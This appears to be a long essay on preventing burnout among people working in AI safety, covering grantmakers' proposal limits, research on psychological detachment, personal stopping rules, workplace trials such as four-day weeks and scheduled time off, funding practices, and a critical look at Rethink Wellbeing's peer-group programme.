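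Refusing is probably hardest when the proposal is good. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker regularly saw proposals that might have met the bar get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Hiring can ease this, but this week's applicants still need an answer. More staff wouldn't end these refusals, because Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good proposals to prioritize its most important bets.

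Refusing people quickly is part of treating them decently, because they can then apply elsewhere or accept a job offer. For its governance call, Coefficient aimed to answer the first form within three weeks, and within one week for most people, though it warned that some answers might take longer. To keep to this schedule, it usually gave no feedback, so applicants didn't learn whether the problem was their budget, their plan or the whole idea.

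One honest sentence would often be enough to explain a rejection. A grantmaker can tell an applicant that the project is out of scope, that it falls below the bar, or that nobody has time to evaluate it. Alexander's programme publicly told rejected applicants that many had great ideas, but that it sometimes couldn't evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable funding them. Giving the real reason is kinder than inventing a flaw, and it stops people from abandoning a good project for the wrong reason. The grantmaker can also name a more suitable funder, but should only invite people to reapply if they would have a real chance.

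Funders also owe people an explanation when plans change. After Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting closed in February 2026, Coefficient decided to wind down the fund behind it. It contacted all the applicants, continued to evaluate their proposals and warned that it would fund fewer than it had planned. When the LTFF closed, it passed almost all its live applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' consent.

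### Mentors and model testers

Mentors can use the same steps. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* (2026) describes a nine-week programme with an application deadline, about 25 fellows and a weekly meeting between each fellow and their mentor. A mentor with two free hours a week can take two fellows and refuse a third before the programme starts. Pivotal's research managers help with planning and careers, which leaves the mentor more time for the research. Strong projects can continue for up to six months, so the mentor should decide whether to keep working with current fellows before agreeing to new ones. A mentor choosing from short applications may refuse the best of the three applicants without knowing it.

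Model testers have less control over what arrives. Founders Pledge (2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 under which developers give government agencies up to 30 days (about 21 working days) of early access to new models. If two models arrive together, the testers have to split that time between them. A small team can't refuse an important model just because it is busy, so it has to limit how deeply it tests each one.

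A testing team can rank its tests in advance by how much harm a missed ability could cause, and reuse earlier results where the new model has hardly changed. If the first tests show that the model needs the strictest safeguards, more tests of the same ability won't change that. Routine tests can go to contractors or automated systems. When time runs out, the report should list the tests that nobody ran, so that no one mistakes them for tests the model passed. Testers may still miss something dangerous, and a serious gap in testing is a reason to ask for a later release.

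### Signs that a limit has failed

Silent delays are often the first sign of an overloaded queue. In 2023 the LTFF was short of money and put about 40% of the grants above its bar on hold. One person who had applied in April said they had emailed twice in four months without a reply, and the fund apologised. Its median response time had recently been 29 days, which shows that a short median can hide very long waits. One forum reader suggested publishing the time by which 95% of applicants have an answer, and reviewing any application that has waited twice as long as the median. The Transformative AI Fund has declined to promise a response time until it is confident it can meet one.

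Exceptions for acquaintances are another sign. A friend's proposal arrives after the deadline, or a colleague introduces someone over dinner, and the grantmaker agrees to take a quick look. James finds such introductions awkward and asks people to check with both sides first. Some exceptions are justified, such as when a project will collapse within a week. But if the grantmaker would have turned away a stranger with the same proposal, the limit now applies only to people without connections. A written list of exceptions makes this easier to notice.

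Evening reviews are harder to spot because they prevent a backlog. If 12 proposals arrive every week and a grantmaker with capacity for 10 has no backlog, she is probably finishing the other two at home. Mowshowitz said his evaluation work had become largely continuous, since he could always learn more about an organisation or try to steer more money. Response times alone won't show the extra hours, so the team also needs an honest record of them.

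## Stopping for the day and switching off

A grantmaker who gives up evening reviews may still spend the evening thinking about them. Psychologists use the term "psychological detachment" to mean neither working nor thinking about work during time off. *Recovery from job stress* (Sonnentag and Fritz, 2014) describes it as getting involved in something else, such as a hobby or a child's problems at school. Detachment doesn't have to be pleasant. Someone who worries about their health all evening has detached from work, though they probably won't feel rested.

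Sonnentag and Fritz also explain why people find it hardest to switch off when they most need to. After a stressful day, people are still tense, and the tension brings the day's events back to mind. They may also worry about tomorrow or work late to prepare for it. All of this keeps them tense, sometimes until the next morning.

### Evidence on detachment

Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis on Antecedents and Outcomes of Detachment from Work*, pooled 91 samples with 38,124 employees, mostly in Europe. These are some of the average correlations they found. A negative number means that people who detached more scored lower on that measure.

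| Outcome | Correlation with detachment |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | −0.42 |
| Exhaustion | −0.36 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.32 |
| Sleep | 0.30 |
| Task performance | 0.09 |
| Work motivation | 0.04 (may be zero) |
| Creativity | −0.11 |

People who switch off from work tend to feel better, but they do their jobs only slightly better. Detachment shares about 13% of its variation with exhaustion and less than 1% with task performance. People who switch off are also slightly less creative, perhaps because people with a new idea keep thinking about it at home.

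The kind of thought matters. As *My Mind is Working Overtime* points out, someone who scores low on detachment may be thinking about an interesting question or worrying about a conflict. Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah found a correlation of 0.42 between detachment and sleep in studies that asked about negative thoughts, but 0.22 in those that asked about work thoughts in general. A researcher who enjoys thinking about a proof while washing up probably has less to worry about than one who keeps replaying an argument with their manager.

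Cause and effect are harder to establish. Many of the studies surveyed people only once, and nearly all relied on self-reports. In studies where people kept a diary for several days, the correlations with sleep and fatigue were about half as large. Exhaustion may also make it harder to switch off, and a heavy workload could cause both.

Sonnentag, Binnewies and Mojza (2010), in *Staying well and engaged when demands are high*, followed 309 human service employees for a year and found that poor detachment from work predicted emotional exhaustion. Among people with demanding jobs, stress-related physical complaints also rose less in those who detached well. But Kinnunen and Mäkikangas (2023), in *Longitudinal Profiles of Recovery-Enhancing Processes*, describe the research as mixed. Some studies found that poor detachment predicted a rise in exhaustion 6 to 12 months later, while others, with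 follow-ups after 4 to 24 months, did not. One found the reverse, that exhausted people detached less six months later.

A diary study can also compare the same person on different days, so stable differences in personality can't explain the results. *Leader support for recovery* (Sonnentag, 2024) did this with 152 employees and found that better detachment from work went with less exhaustion and a more rested start to the morning. An easy day at work could still explain both the relaxed evening and the good morning. Switching off probably reduces exhaustion, and exhaustion probably makes it harder to switch off, but nobody knows how large either effect is.

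### Deciding what is enough

The survey respondent who wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough" added that they almost never felt they had done enough for the day. Someone who can't rely on that feeling can instead set a stopping rule in the morning, before they are tired or behind.

It helps for a daily target to include both tasks and a stopping time. A grantmaker might decide that two proposals are enough for Tuesday, and that she will stop at half past five even if she has finished only one. Without the time limit, one difficult proposal could take up her evening, and without the tasks she might not know whether she had done what mattered. She should base the target on an ordinary day, because one based on her best day would make most days feel like failures.

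*Altruistic perfectionism, burnout, and moral demandingness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that people set a limit on their donations in advance and spend the rest on staying healthy and happy, so they don't have to agonise over every $5 milkshake. With a limit on working hours, people likewise don't have to agonise every evening over when to stop.

Missing the target several days in a row is a reason to shorten the list. In a talk about burnout, Helen Toner described taking on too much when she worked at Coefficient Giving. She responded by pushing herself harder, until on some days she wanted to run away and live by the ocean. When she finally told her manager, Holden Karnofsky, he pointed out that working evenings and weekends might give her 25% or 50% more time. She guessed that choosing her tasks better might make her five or ten times as effective.

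### Writing down what is left

People tend to remember interrupted tasks, which psychologists call the Zeigarnik effect. *Ovsiankina's Great Relief* cites studies in which people with unfinished tasks at the end of the day or week detached less from work and brooded about it more. A grantmaker with an unbounded workload will always have unfinished tasks, and so needs some way to set them aside when the day ends.

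Putting every task into one trusted list is an idea from the productivity system Getting Things Done that Spencer Greenberg recommended to 80,000 Hours. People who keep tasks in their inbox, a notebook and their head can never be sure they haven't forgotten one, so they keep checking.

Each entry should be a specific next step. "Biosecurity proposal" leaves the thinking for later, while most of it is already done in "Tuesday at ten, ask the second referee whether the team finished its last project." *A field experiment on the effects of weekly planning behaviour* gives a similar reason to think planning could reduce rumination, since people who write down each remaining step may worry about it less.

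Sometimes it may be better to finish the task. If a memo needs only 40 more minutes, finishing it on Saturday morning could be more restful than thinking about it until Monday. This works as an exception, but a grantmaker with 12 more proposals waiting can't finish them all this way.

A list also does little to help with anger or embarrassment. *App-based self-trainings targeting strain recovery and their effect on concentration* describes an exercise for these feelings called "Unload your thoughts", in which people tell someone what went wrong that day and finish with what went well.

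### Times, devices and AI news

Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah found a correlation of −0.31 between detachment from work and doing work activities in time off. Part of this is true almost by definition, since nobody can be detached from work while answering work email. But a phone also makes it easy to start working without deciding to.

Toner kept work email off her phone and left her laptop at the office on weeknights. Some of her friends spent every Saturday without technology. She suggested that people who constantly check their email ask colleagues to call about anything urgent. Someone who works from home could shut the laptop in a cupboard, which is less effective than leaving it in another building but still makes them think before opening it.

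Time off also has to be deliberate. When Toner asked overworked people about their last break, some said they had got nothing done on Sunday. But they had spent that day trying to work, so they hadn't rested.

AI news is harder to limit because people in the field need some of it. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one general news story a day, and often finds even that not worth reading. For AI, he recommends choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the constant stream of posts. A policy adviser might follow one legislative tracker and one newsletter, and read them at 12:30. She could choose sources that had changed something she did in the past month.

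Checking for updates more often can keep people frightened. Greenberg has a friend who is afraid of flying, checks the weather forecast constantly and flies only when it is perfect. After each safe flight, he concludes that flying is safe if he checks, so he never learns that it is safe in general. The comparison isn't exact, because flying is safe and advanced AI may not be. But reading every update doesn't make anyone safer, and Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time it only reminds people of a danger they already knew about.

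### Rest that restores

Many people rest by scrolling through social media and end up reading about AI. Greenberg suggests replacing this with "glad you did it" activities, which meet the same need but don't feel like a waste of time afterwards. A walk or a call with a friend might do, but learning a programming language probably wouldn't, because it is another kind of work.

Sonnentag and Fritz cite studies in which people detached from work better if they exercised or did something absorbing with others. Exercise alone may not be enough. Kinnunen and Mäkikangas surveyed 664 Finnish employees in three successive years and concluded that detachment and good sleep mattered more for wellbeing than physical activity. One group was physically active but had trouble detaching from work and slept poorly. A researcher who listens to AI podcasts on every run could easily belong to that group.

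People who feel too low to want to do anything can borrow an exercise from behavioural activation, a treatment for depression. They list things they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy one of them, do it, and rate how it went. Greenberg says people usually enjoy it more than they predicted.

Friends outside the field can make it easier to switch off, because they are less likely to bring up AI at dinner. They also help when work goes badly. Toner took up horse riding again after a five-year break, and recommends having sources of joy and meaning that don't depend on one's impact.

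Spending time with people who think AI risk is far-fetched can be lonely, and 28% of Greenberg's respondents reported relationship difficulties connected to their work. He advises people to talk about how the work affects them rather than argue about the facts. A sister who doubts that AI could kill everyone can still sympathise with someone who has slept badly for a week. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, doubted that this would work with some of her friends and family. Some people will need at least one friend who shares their worry.

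### A sample week

The grantmaker who receives 12 proposals a week spends an hour in total declining four at first reading, and four hours on each of the other eight. That comes to 33 hours, which leaves seven hours of a 40-hour week for everything else.

| Day | Hours | Enough for the day | Time off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9:00–17:30 | Read all 12 proposals, decline four, decide on one | Climbing with a friend who is a nurse |
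| Tuesday | 9:00–17:30 | Decide on two | Dinner at home, phone in another room |
| Wednesday | 11:00–19:30 | Decide on two, with late calls to California | A slow morning |
| Thursday | 9:00–17:30 | Decide on two | Nothing planned |
| Friday | 9:00–17:30 | Decide on one, meet her manager, plan next week | Choir |
| Saturday | None | No work or AI news | A long walk, then a film |
| Sunday | None | No work or AI news | Lunch with family |

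She takes half an hour for lunch, reads AI news for 15 minutes afterwards and spends the last ten minutes of each day updating her task list. If a task comes to mind on Sunday, she writes it on paper and copies it into the list on Monday. A parent or someone with a long commute would need a different timetable, but could use the same rules.

A researcher can't promise that an experiment will work by Thursday, so he should define enough work for the day by what he does. Three planned runs and an honest note on each would be enough, even if all three fail. He can set the software to stop an overnight run if it goes wrong, so he doesn't have to wake up and check.

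The grantmaker's colleagues phone her in emergencies. She works only if waiting until morning would cause serious harm or permanently close off an important option, and if she can do something about it that nobody on duty can. She would work if two founders had to answer another job offer by midnight, but not because of an impressive new model or an angry email from an applicant. She takes the same number of hours off later that week. If this happens more than about twice a month, the team should share the calls on a rota, because they have become a normal part of the job.

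### Guilt and the boom-and-bust cycle

Someone with a good timetable may still feel guilty all evening. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that fear drives people to work extremely hard until they can't keep it up and crash. One respondent had swung between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". Guilt about the lost weeks can then lead to another period of overwork.

Sprints feel productive because people remember the long weeks and overlook the short ones that follow. Three weeks of 65 hours followed by two of 15 come to 225 hours, the same as five weeks of 45. The steady worker would probably get more done, because the last hours of a 65-hour week tend to be less productive.

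Rodriguez told Greenberg that fear still seemed like a proportionate response to the risks. He described an exercise from David Burns, who helped popularise cognitive behavioural therapy. People imagine a magic dial that controls how strongly they feel an emotion, and decide where they would set it. Burns noticed that some patients resisted treatment because they thought their therapist wanted to turn the emotion down to zero, which seemed wrong to them. Rodriguez said she would turn her fear down a long way, but not completely.

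A grantmaker could try this with guilt. Suppose her guilt is at 80 out of 100 when she leaves work, and she would choose 15. At 15 she would still notice that she had forgotten to send an applicant a promised answer. The other 65 points make her miserable at dinner without helping any applicant. Greenberg also compares guilt to a smoke detector, which can go off when there is no fire. When she feels guilty, she can ask whether she has broken a moral standard that she would apply to other people. Forgetting the applicant might count, but working 40 hours a week instead of 80 probably wouldn't.

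Many people keep the guilt because they believe they would stop working without it. Greenberg uses the terms of Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast, who calls harsh self-criticism "dirty fuel" and motives that don't cause the same psychological harm "clean fuel". Self-criticism often does keep people working, but it can wear them out.

Greenberg doesn't think anyone can simply switch from one to the other, and suggests experimenting on small tasks. A researcher who reads papers mainly to avoid looking ignorant could pick one question that interests her and read for an afternoon with only that in mind. If she learns as much as usual, she can try it on something bigger. She may also find that nothing about the subject interests her, which would help her decide whether to spend another year on it.

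### Trials and survey answers

Only some of this advice has evidence from trials. *Promoting recovery in daily life* cites a pooled analysis of 30 studies, with 3,725 participants, of programmes that aimed to help people detach from work. The programmes improved detachment by an average of d = 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant would detach better than about 64% of people without the training. Longer programmes worked better.

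Other programmes that taught mindfulness, stress management or ways to separate work from private life also improved detachment. This gives some indirect support to Toner's rules about fixed times and devices, although the trials tested whole programmes rather than those rules. Better detachment also doesn't prove that anyone avoided burnout. There is good evidence for behavioural activation as a treatment for depression, but depression is a different problem from having a busy week.

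The case for daily targets, one news story a day and "clean fuel" rests mostly on opinion and personal experience. Greenberg cited no trial of the magic dial. These ideas are easy to try, so weak evidence is less of a problem than it would be for a drug. Someone could keep a target for two weeks, note how they sleep and drop it if nothing changes.

Greenberg's team also asked respondents what had helped them most. As a share of the people who had tried each one, therapy, medication and talking to friends and family were mentioned most often. Some respondents also said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, so doing less may not help everyone.

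These answers can't show what works. People often start therapy when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better three months later without it. The survey had no similar untreated group for comparison. People also chose their own remedies, so those who took medication may have been more ill, with more room to improve. The survey was also small. If 15 people had tried medication, three of them would change the result by 20 percentage points.

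Trial evidence supports therapy and medication for depression and anxiety disorders, but few respondents appeared to have either condition. The survey is a reasonable source of things to try, but its ranking deserves little weight.

### Why rest at all?

Suppose a researcher has had a good week and wants to spend Sunday at the beach. She could justify it by saying that rest will help her do more good, or that her own life matters too. If the beach would do nothing for her work, only the second reason supports going.

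The argument that rest improves work can persuade people who care only about results. Greenberg points out that even an athlete who wants only an Olympic medal doesn't train at full effort every day. Toner thinks the argument is true, and that it is the only one that persuades some people. They can also decide how much to rest by watching how it affects their work.

The evidence on detachment supports this argument more strongly for avoiding exhaustion than for doing better work on Monday, since detachment's correlation with task performance was only 0.09. Someone who felt fine and could work productively on Sunday would have no reason to stop.

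Justifying rest by its benefit to work also invites self-deception. Greenberg argues that people who must justify everything by its impact will invent impact-based reasons for things they want anyway, such as seeing their friends. Rest can then become another task. A former effective altruism organiser allowed himself films and dancing again because he needed them to keep working. But he was impatient for the films to refresh him, tried to think of useful ways to dance, and ended up feeling worse than before. Other people distrust this argument for rest because it is so convenient. Rodriguez replied that something can be both pleasant and useful.

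Toner also told her audience to look after themselves "because you're a human and you matter". *Altruistic perfectionism, burnout, and moral demandingness* asks readers to remember that "I count as one person" when they add up whom they can help. The researcher presumably wants to prevent a catastrophe so that people can go on having friends, children and days at the beach, and these things should matter in her own life too. This reason to look after herself doesn't depend on any study of productivity, so she can see her friends simply because she likes them.

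But she counts as only one person. If her work on Sunday might protect thousands of people, an afternoon at the beach matters very little by comparison. To justify going, she also has to claim that people may give their own lives more weight than a stranger's. Most people accept this to some extent, but it is hard to say how much more weight is allowed, and someone could use the claim to excuse doing almost nothing. The same post argues that an easy action that helps 99 people is 99% as good as a hard one that helps 100, which is true, but an easy action that helps ten people is only 10% as good.

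Greenberg avoids the question of permission by rejecting objective moral obligations. He advises people to find out what they value for its own sake and to balance those values, since they will feel the ones they neglect more strongly. He admits that many philosophers disagree. Anyone who believes in such obligations can reply that the researcher's wants don't determine what she owes others.

When an audience member asked whether the productivity argument makes the problem worse, Toner said it was a hard line to walk, and that productivity was only one of several reasons not to overwork. A sensible way to combine these reasons is to set a minimum amount of rest that needs no justification, such as enough sleep and one free day a week, and to judge any further time off partly by its effect on the work. The researcher could then go to the beach on Sunday without checking whether she worked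 better on Monday. If she also wanted Wednesday afternoons off, it would be fair to ask how that would affect her research.

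## What managers and funders can change

A researcher can decide to take Sundays off, but she needs her manager or funder to hire someone to share her work or to turn a six-month grant into a two-year one. Managers and funders also have to choose between changing the job and paying for help coping with it, such as a mindfulness course.

### Changing the job or teaching people to cope

The most useful comparison comes from medicine. Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2017), in *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians*, pooled 19 controlled studies of 20 programmes, with 1,550 physicians in total. Twelve programmes taught individual doctors mindfulness, communication skills or other ways to cope. The other eight changed the job, five only by rescheduling shifts or cutting workload and three through wider changes such as better teamwork.

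Changing the job reduced exhaustion by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for programmes aimed at individuals. On the exhaustion scale of the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which runs from 0 to 54 in the version for caring jobs, those are drops of about 4 points and less than 2 points. If the two approaches worked equally well, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 25.

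There were only eight programmes, and the three most ambitious also included some training for individuals. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to one approach or the other, so the hospitals that changed the job may have differed in other ways. None of the studies picked out doctors who were already badly burned out, so we can't tell what would help them most.

A later review, *Contribution of a positive psychology-based conceptual framework in reducing physician burnout*, reached a similar conclusion. Six of nine programmes that changed working conditions had a statistically significant benefit, compared with four of 12 aimed at individuals. The two reviews probably share some studies, so this is only partly new evidence. *Psychosocial interventions for managing occupational stress and burnout among medical doctors*, however, describes the results of purely organisational changes as mixed.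 Doctors will always have to make decisions that could kill someone, whatever their shifts, and a manager in AI safety likewise can't remove the possibility that a tester will miss something dangerous.

Evidence from other workplaces on programmes aimed at individual workers is discouraging. Fleming's *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* used a survey of 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations to compare participants in resilience training, mindfulness, wellbeing apps and similar schemes with non-participants. The participants were no better off on any of several measures.

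People who already feel bad may be more likely to sign up, which could hide a real benefit. Fleming tried to reduce this problem in an earlier version with a smaller sample, *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (2023). He compared participants with similar people who hadn't taken part, but this works only for differences that the survey measured. But he also cites two trials by other researchers that found few or no benefits from workplace wellness programmes. Low take-up is another problem. In a trial of a mindfulness app at two British organisations, only about 13% of workers took part, so even an app that helped everyone who used it would have done little for the workforce as a whole.

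These schemes were meant to keep a whole workforce well, so the results aren't evidence against therapy for someone with depression. Fleming concludes in *Study finds no evidence that individual-level mental health interventions improve employees' well-being* (2024) that employers should be more ambitious and change the workplace as well as the worker.

This research only partly applies to AI safety. A hospital can shorten a doctor's shift, but a grantmaker mostly sets her own hours and can undo a shorter day by working at home. For her, the closest equivalent to a shorter shift is taking in fewer proposals. The office workers Fleming studied are more like her, though many of them work for large employers. The manager of a six-person team can ask each person what is wrong before buying everyone an app.

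### Shorter weeks and predictable evenings

The largest trial of a four-day week, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, covered 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six countries. According to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, each company first had about eight weeks to cut unnecessary meetings and other wasted time. Employees then worked fewer hours at full pay for six months. The Jerusalem Post reports that burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a 1-to-5 scale, while job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a 0-to-10 scale.

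The trial also had a comparison group of 285 employees whose hours stayed the same. Armitage, Souter and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* that this group didn't improve, and that the people whose hours fell most improved most. These results make it less likely that cutting meetings explains the whole benefit. Still, the companies had volunteered, and the employees rated themselves, knowing that good results might let them keep the extra day off.

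More than 90% of the companies kept the shorter week, but the study didn't measure company-wide output. Armitage and colleagues cite a British trial in which revenue held steady across the companies, and another at an English council that maintained or improved 22 of its 24 performance measures. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (Utzet, Soler and colleagues, 2026) found only 15 studies and reports on shorter hours at full pay. Most found mental health benefits, though little is known about long-term effects. In one, Swedish social workers who worked a quarter less felt less exhausted but found emergencies as stressful as before.

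Many AI safety organisations would hesitate to give up a fifth of their hours, especially if they expect advanced AI within a few years. Their staff might also spend the free day working. A manager who rejects the four-day week could still copy the eight weeks of preparation, since cutting useless meetings saves time on any schedule.

An experiment at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) is closer to life in a small, ambitious team. Perlow and Porter (2009), in *Making Time Off Predictable*, began with four consultants working for an important new client. Each had to take one full day off in the middle of the week, and BCG added a fifth consultant so that the client still had the equivalent of four full-time staff. In a second team, without extra staff, each person had one scheduled night a week with no work or messages after 6 p.m.

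The consultants resisted at first. Some worried about their promotion prospects, and some felt guilty whether they worked or not. But people on the second team took 98% of their scheduled nights off in the week planned. Ten more teams then tried the night off. After five months, teams with scheduled time off scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than other teams on six questions about their work, covering topics such as job satisfaction and work–life balance.

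BCG didn't assign teams at random, and Perlow and Porter reported on satisfaction rather than burnout. Knowledge at Wharton adds that the head of the Boston office strongly supported the idea and gave the researchers a year to study the staff and find the right first team. A sceptical director who announces a night off by email can't count on the same result. Consulting projects also end, unlike a grantmaker's queue. Still, the experiment shows that people who believe they must always be available are sometimes wrong.

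The evidence is stronger for giving people more control over their time. *The Effect of Employee-Oriented Flexible Work on Mental Health* describes a trial in the IT division of a large American firm, which randomly assigned groups of staff, 865 people in all, to carry on as before or to get more say over when, where and how they worked. After a year, the programme had reduced burnout. MIT Sloan describes a similar programme, quite possibly the same one, that also included training supervisors to support the change and reconsidering the number of daily meetings. But many AI safety researchers can already work from home at odd hours, so they may gain less from more freedom than from a manager who tells them what can wait.

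### What a manager can do on Monday

It makes sense to reduce the work before the hours. A team of four might be testing a new model, writing two papers, advising a ministry and mentoring five fellows. If the manager tells everyone to leave at half past five but keeps all these commitments, someone will finish a paper at home. She could instead postpone the second paper until spring and take only two fellows next time. Some of the postponed work will be valuable, so she should say openly that she chose to accept that loss. Otherwise a conscientious researcher may try to do the work at the weekend.

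Each remaining project needs one person who makes the decisions and a description of a good result. The manager should also say which project comes first when two conflict. Feedback is most useful while there is still time to act on it. The BCG teams met weekly to check whether people had taken their time off, how they felt, and whether they could keep working this way until the project ended. One project manager estimated that 30% of the discussion was about how they worked, compared with perhaps 5% in a normal team meeting.

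BCG staff could also submit worries anonymously before the meeting. In a team of three, everyone will guess who wrote the note, so a small organisation could ask a trusted outsider to collect complaints instead. Limits such as a free evening are easier to agree on before the first crisis than during it. One reader of a post about mental health in AI safety suggested that newcomers write down their limits and main burnout risks before they start, then share the plan with their manager.

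#### Cover and rotation

Time off is hard to enjoy if nobody else can answer questions about your work. One BCG team gave every piece of work a main owner and at least one backup. Everyone posted a short update each evening so the backup could take over. Two grantmakers could do this for their urgent cases by swapping a few lines on what each applicant is waiting for. Doing it for every case would take too long, and most applicants can wait a week.

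Model testing needs a different kind of cover, because the intense periods can come close together. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, advertised for an engineer to run test campaigns "every couple of weeks". At that pace, the next campaign may begin before a tester has rested from the last one. If a team has six testers and each campaign needs four, everyone can sit out one campaign in three and spend the time on tools, old results or a holiday. The testers would need to share their knowledge of each model, and the team would be somewhat slower when its best tester was sitting out.

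No trial shows that rotation prevents burnout among model testers. The case for it is based on what strains them. People who described distress at Britain's AI Security Institute mentioned the intense testing before each release.

#### Leave on paper and leave in practice

Several AI safety organisations offer generous leave. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives staff unlimited vacation plus three weeks of "mandated" breaks, split between the middle and end of the year, when the whole organisation stops (*Benefits and Perks*, 2025). An advertisement for METR's *Head of People* offered unlimited paid time off and said that most staff took four to six weeks a year. Apollo Research's *We're hiring* offers unlimited paid time off and sick leave, and also lists among Apollo's values that staff "make the most of every hour".

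Only METR's figure describes what staff generally do, and it comes from a recruitment page. It could be true of most staff even if a few exhausted people take only one week off. The reports of leave and counselling at the AI Security Institute describe what some employees did, but not what the policy entitled them to.

Unlimited leave makes each person decide how much is acceptable, which is difficult for someone who never feels they have done enough. With a set minimum, they know that at least that much is acceptable. An organisation-wide break also means that fewer messages pile up, but a team that tests models can't close when a new one arrives. Such a team could instead set a minimum of, say, five weeks and have the manager check in June who has taken less than two. The lowest figure in the team matters more than the average, which can look healthy even if one person never takes leave.

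Managers also need to pay attention to how limits on messages work in practice. A manager who has an idea at eleven at night can schedule the message for nine the next morning. If she sends it at once, a nervous new employee may answer that night, even with "no rush" at the top.

Staff will notice how a director treats her own time off. At BCG, one consultant found it helpful to learn that a partner had missed a meeting to take his daughter to visit colleges. A director who takes three weeks off but answers every email teaches staff that they should keep working during leave. She should also make sure that promotions don't go to whoever stays online latest, which the BCG consultants feared would happen.

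### What funders can pay for

Job insecurity is hard for a manager to fix when the organisation's own funding is short-term, but longer grants would help. Suppose staff become unsure whether they will still have jobs four months before each grant ends. They would spend a third of their time in that state with one-year grants, and 11% with three-year grants.

Longer grants give staff more security but leave the funder less flexibility. A project that looked excellent in 2026 may look pointless by 2028, particularly if AI changes as fast as many people in the field expect. One compromise is a three-year grant with a yearly review and a promise of six months' pay if the funder ends it early. Staff would still face some uncertainty, but they wouldn't have to start job hunting every year. No trial seems to have tested whether longer grants reduce burnout, so the argument for them rests on general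 evidence about working conditions.

Funders can also pay for cover when people are away. If four researchers each take six weeks off, the team loses 24 weeks a year, or about half of one person's working year. If the budget covers only those four people's research and the deadlines have no slack, they are implicitly expected to catch up at night. BCG needed a fifth consultant to give four people a day off each week. A small nonprofit might need only a part-time deputy, or an experienced manager shared with two other organisations.

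One writer on mental health in AI safety advised grant applicants to ask for extra money to support themselves or their staff. Some applicants will worry that asking makes them look fragile. A funder could avoid this problem by adding a line for management, staff cover and health support to its standard budget form, so that every applicant fills it in. It could pay for management training in the same way, which would suit a field where many people start supervising others quite young.

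#### Hiring more grantmakers

Funders' own grantmakers can be among the most overloaded people in the field. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's post on the shortage asked why funders don't hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for effective altruist charities. The answer was that Coefficient Giving has little trouble getting them to apply, but much more trouble finding people with perhaps six or more years of experience who can manage others and decide what a programme should fund.

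The same respondent argued that mistakes in grantmaking are unusually hard to catch. A senior colleague can review a new researcher's paper before anyone relies on it. A new grantmaker influences large sums, and a busy manager may not be able to tell quickly whether a recommendation is sound. Funders are therefore slow to hire and to let new staff decide alone. The respondent also thought that Coefficient had probably hired too slowly in the past.

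The difficulty of reviewing grants is a good reason to limit what newcomers can approve, but a weaker reason not to hire them. A funder could let a new grantmaker approve grants of up to $50,000, except those with unusual risks, and review one in five afterwards. If she made 40 such grants a year, her manager would have to study eight. These reviews wouldn't prevent bad grants, but they would show whether her judgment was good enough for a higher limit. It would also be unfair to compare her mistakes with those of an ideal grantmaker, since the alternative may be an experienced colleague who is tired from reading proposals all day.

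Managers have little time to supervise new hires, so a funder that plans to hire three junior grantmakers may do better to first move one senior grantmaker from reading proposals to supervising.

### Rethink Wellbeing's peer groups

Some people need help now, and changing their job may take months. Rethink Wellbeing runs an eight-week online programme for people trying to do good through their work. Groups of five or six meet for 90 minutes a week to practise techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. A trained volunteer, supervised by a clinical psychologist, leads each group. The programme takes about five hours a week, and participants pay what they can, which can be nothing. Applications for the winter 2026–27 groups were open until 5 October, and a staff member said that AI safety would be one of the programme's main priorities.

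The organisation's best-known claim is that participants gain about eight productive hours a week, although the same member of staff also gave a range of four to eight. The figure comes from a questionnaire that asks participants, before and after the programme, how many hours they worked in the past week and how much health problems reduced their productivity. *How to increase EAs productive hours by up to 35%* (Inga, Drummond and SamB, 2023) explains the first year's calculation, and *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists impact* (Rethink Wellbeing) gives the second year's.

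| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | 42 | 48 |
| Extra hours worked per week | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Hours added for higher self-rated productivity | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Total | 8.6 | 7.9 |

The totals are similar, but most of the 2023 gain came from longer hours, while most of the 2024 gain came from people feeling that they got more done per hour, though nobody measured their output.

One reader thought the 2023 figure sounded suspiciously high and asked how long the effect lasted and how it compared with other programmes, such as mental health apps. The reply explained the arithmetic and referred the reader to a longer report. The main problem is the missing comparison, because some participants would have felt better anyway, as with the survey respondents who tried therapy. For example, a student who joined during exams might work more hours afterwards because the exams were over.

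Dropouts probably don't change the result much. In 2024, 59 people started, eight dropped out and three didn't complete the week 12 survey. Even if those 11 gained nothing, the average gain would be 6.4 hours. Rethink Wellbeing says it has replicated its results for a third year, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But repeating a study without a comparison group tends to repeat the same bias.

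Counting longer hours as a success is also odd when many people in AI safety can't stop working. The 2023 participants worked an average of 23 hours a week before the programme, so many may have been students, part-time workers or people too unwell to do more. A good result for a researcher who already works 60 hours might be a reduction to 50. Rethink Wellbeing says it doesn't emphasise productivity in the programme itself, because an obsession with impact often contributes to poor mental health.

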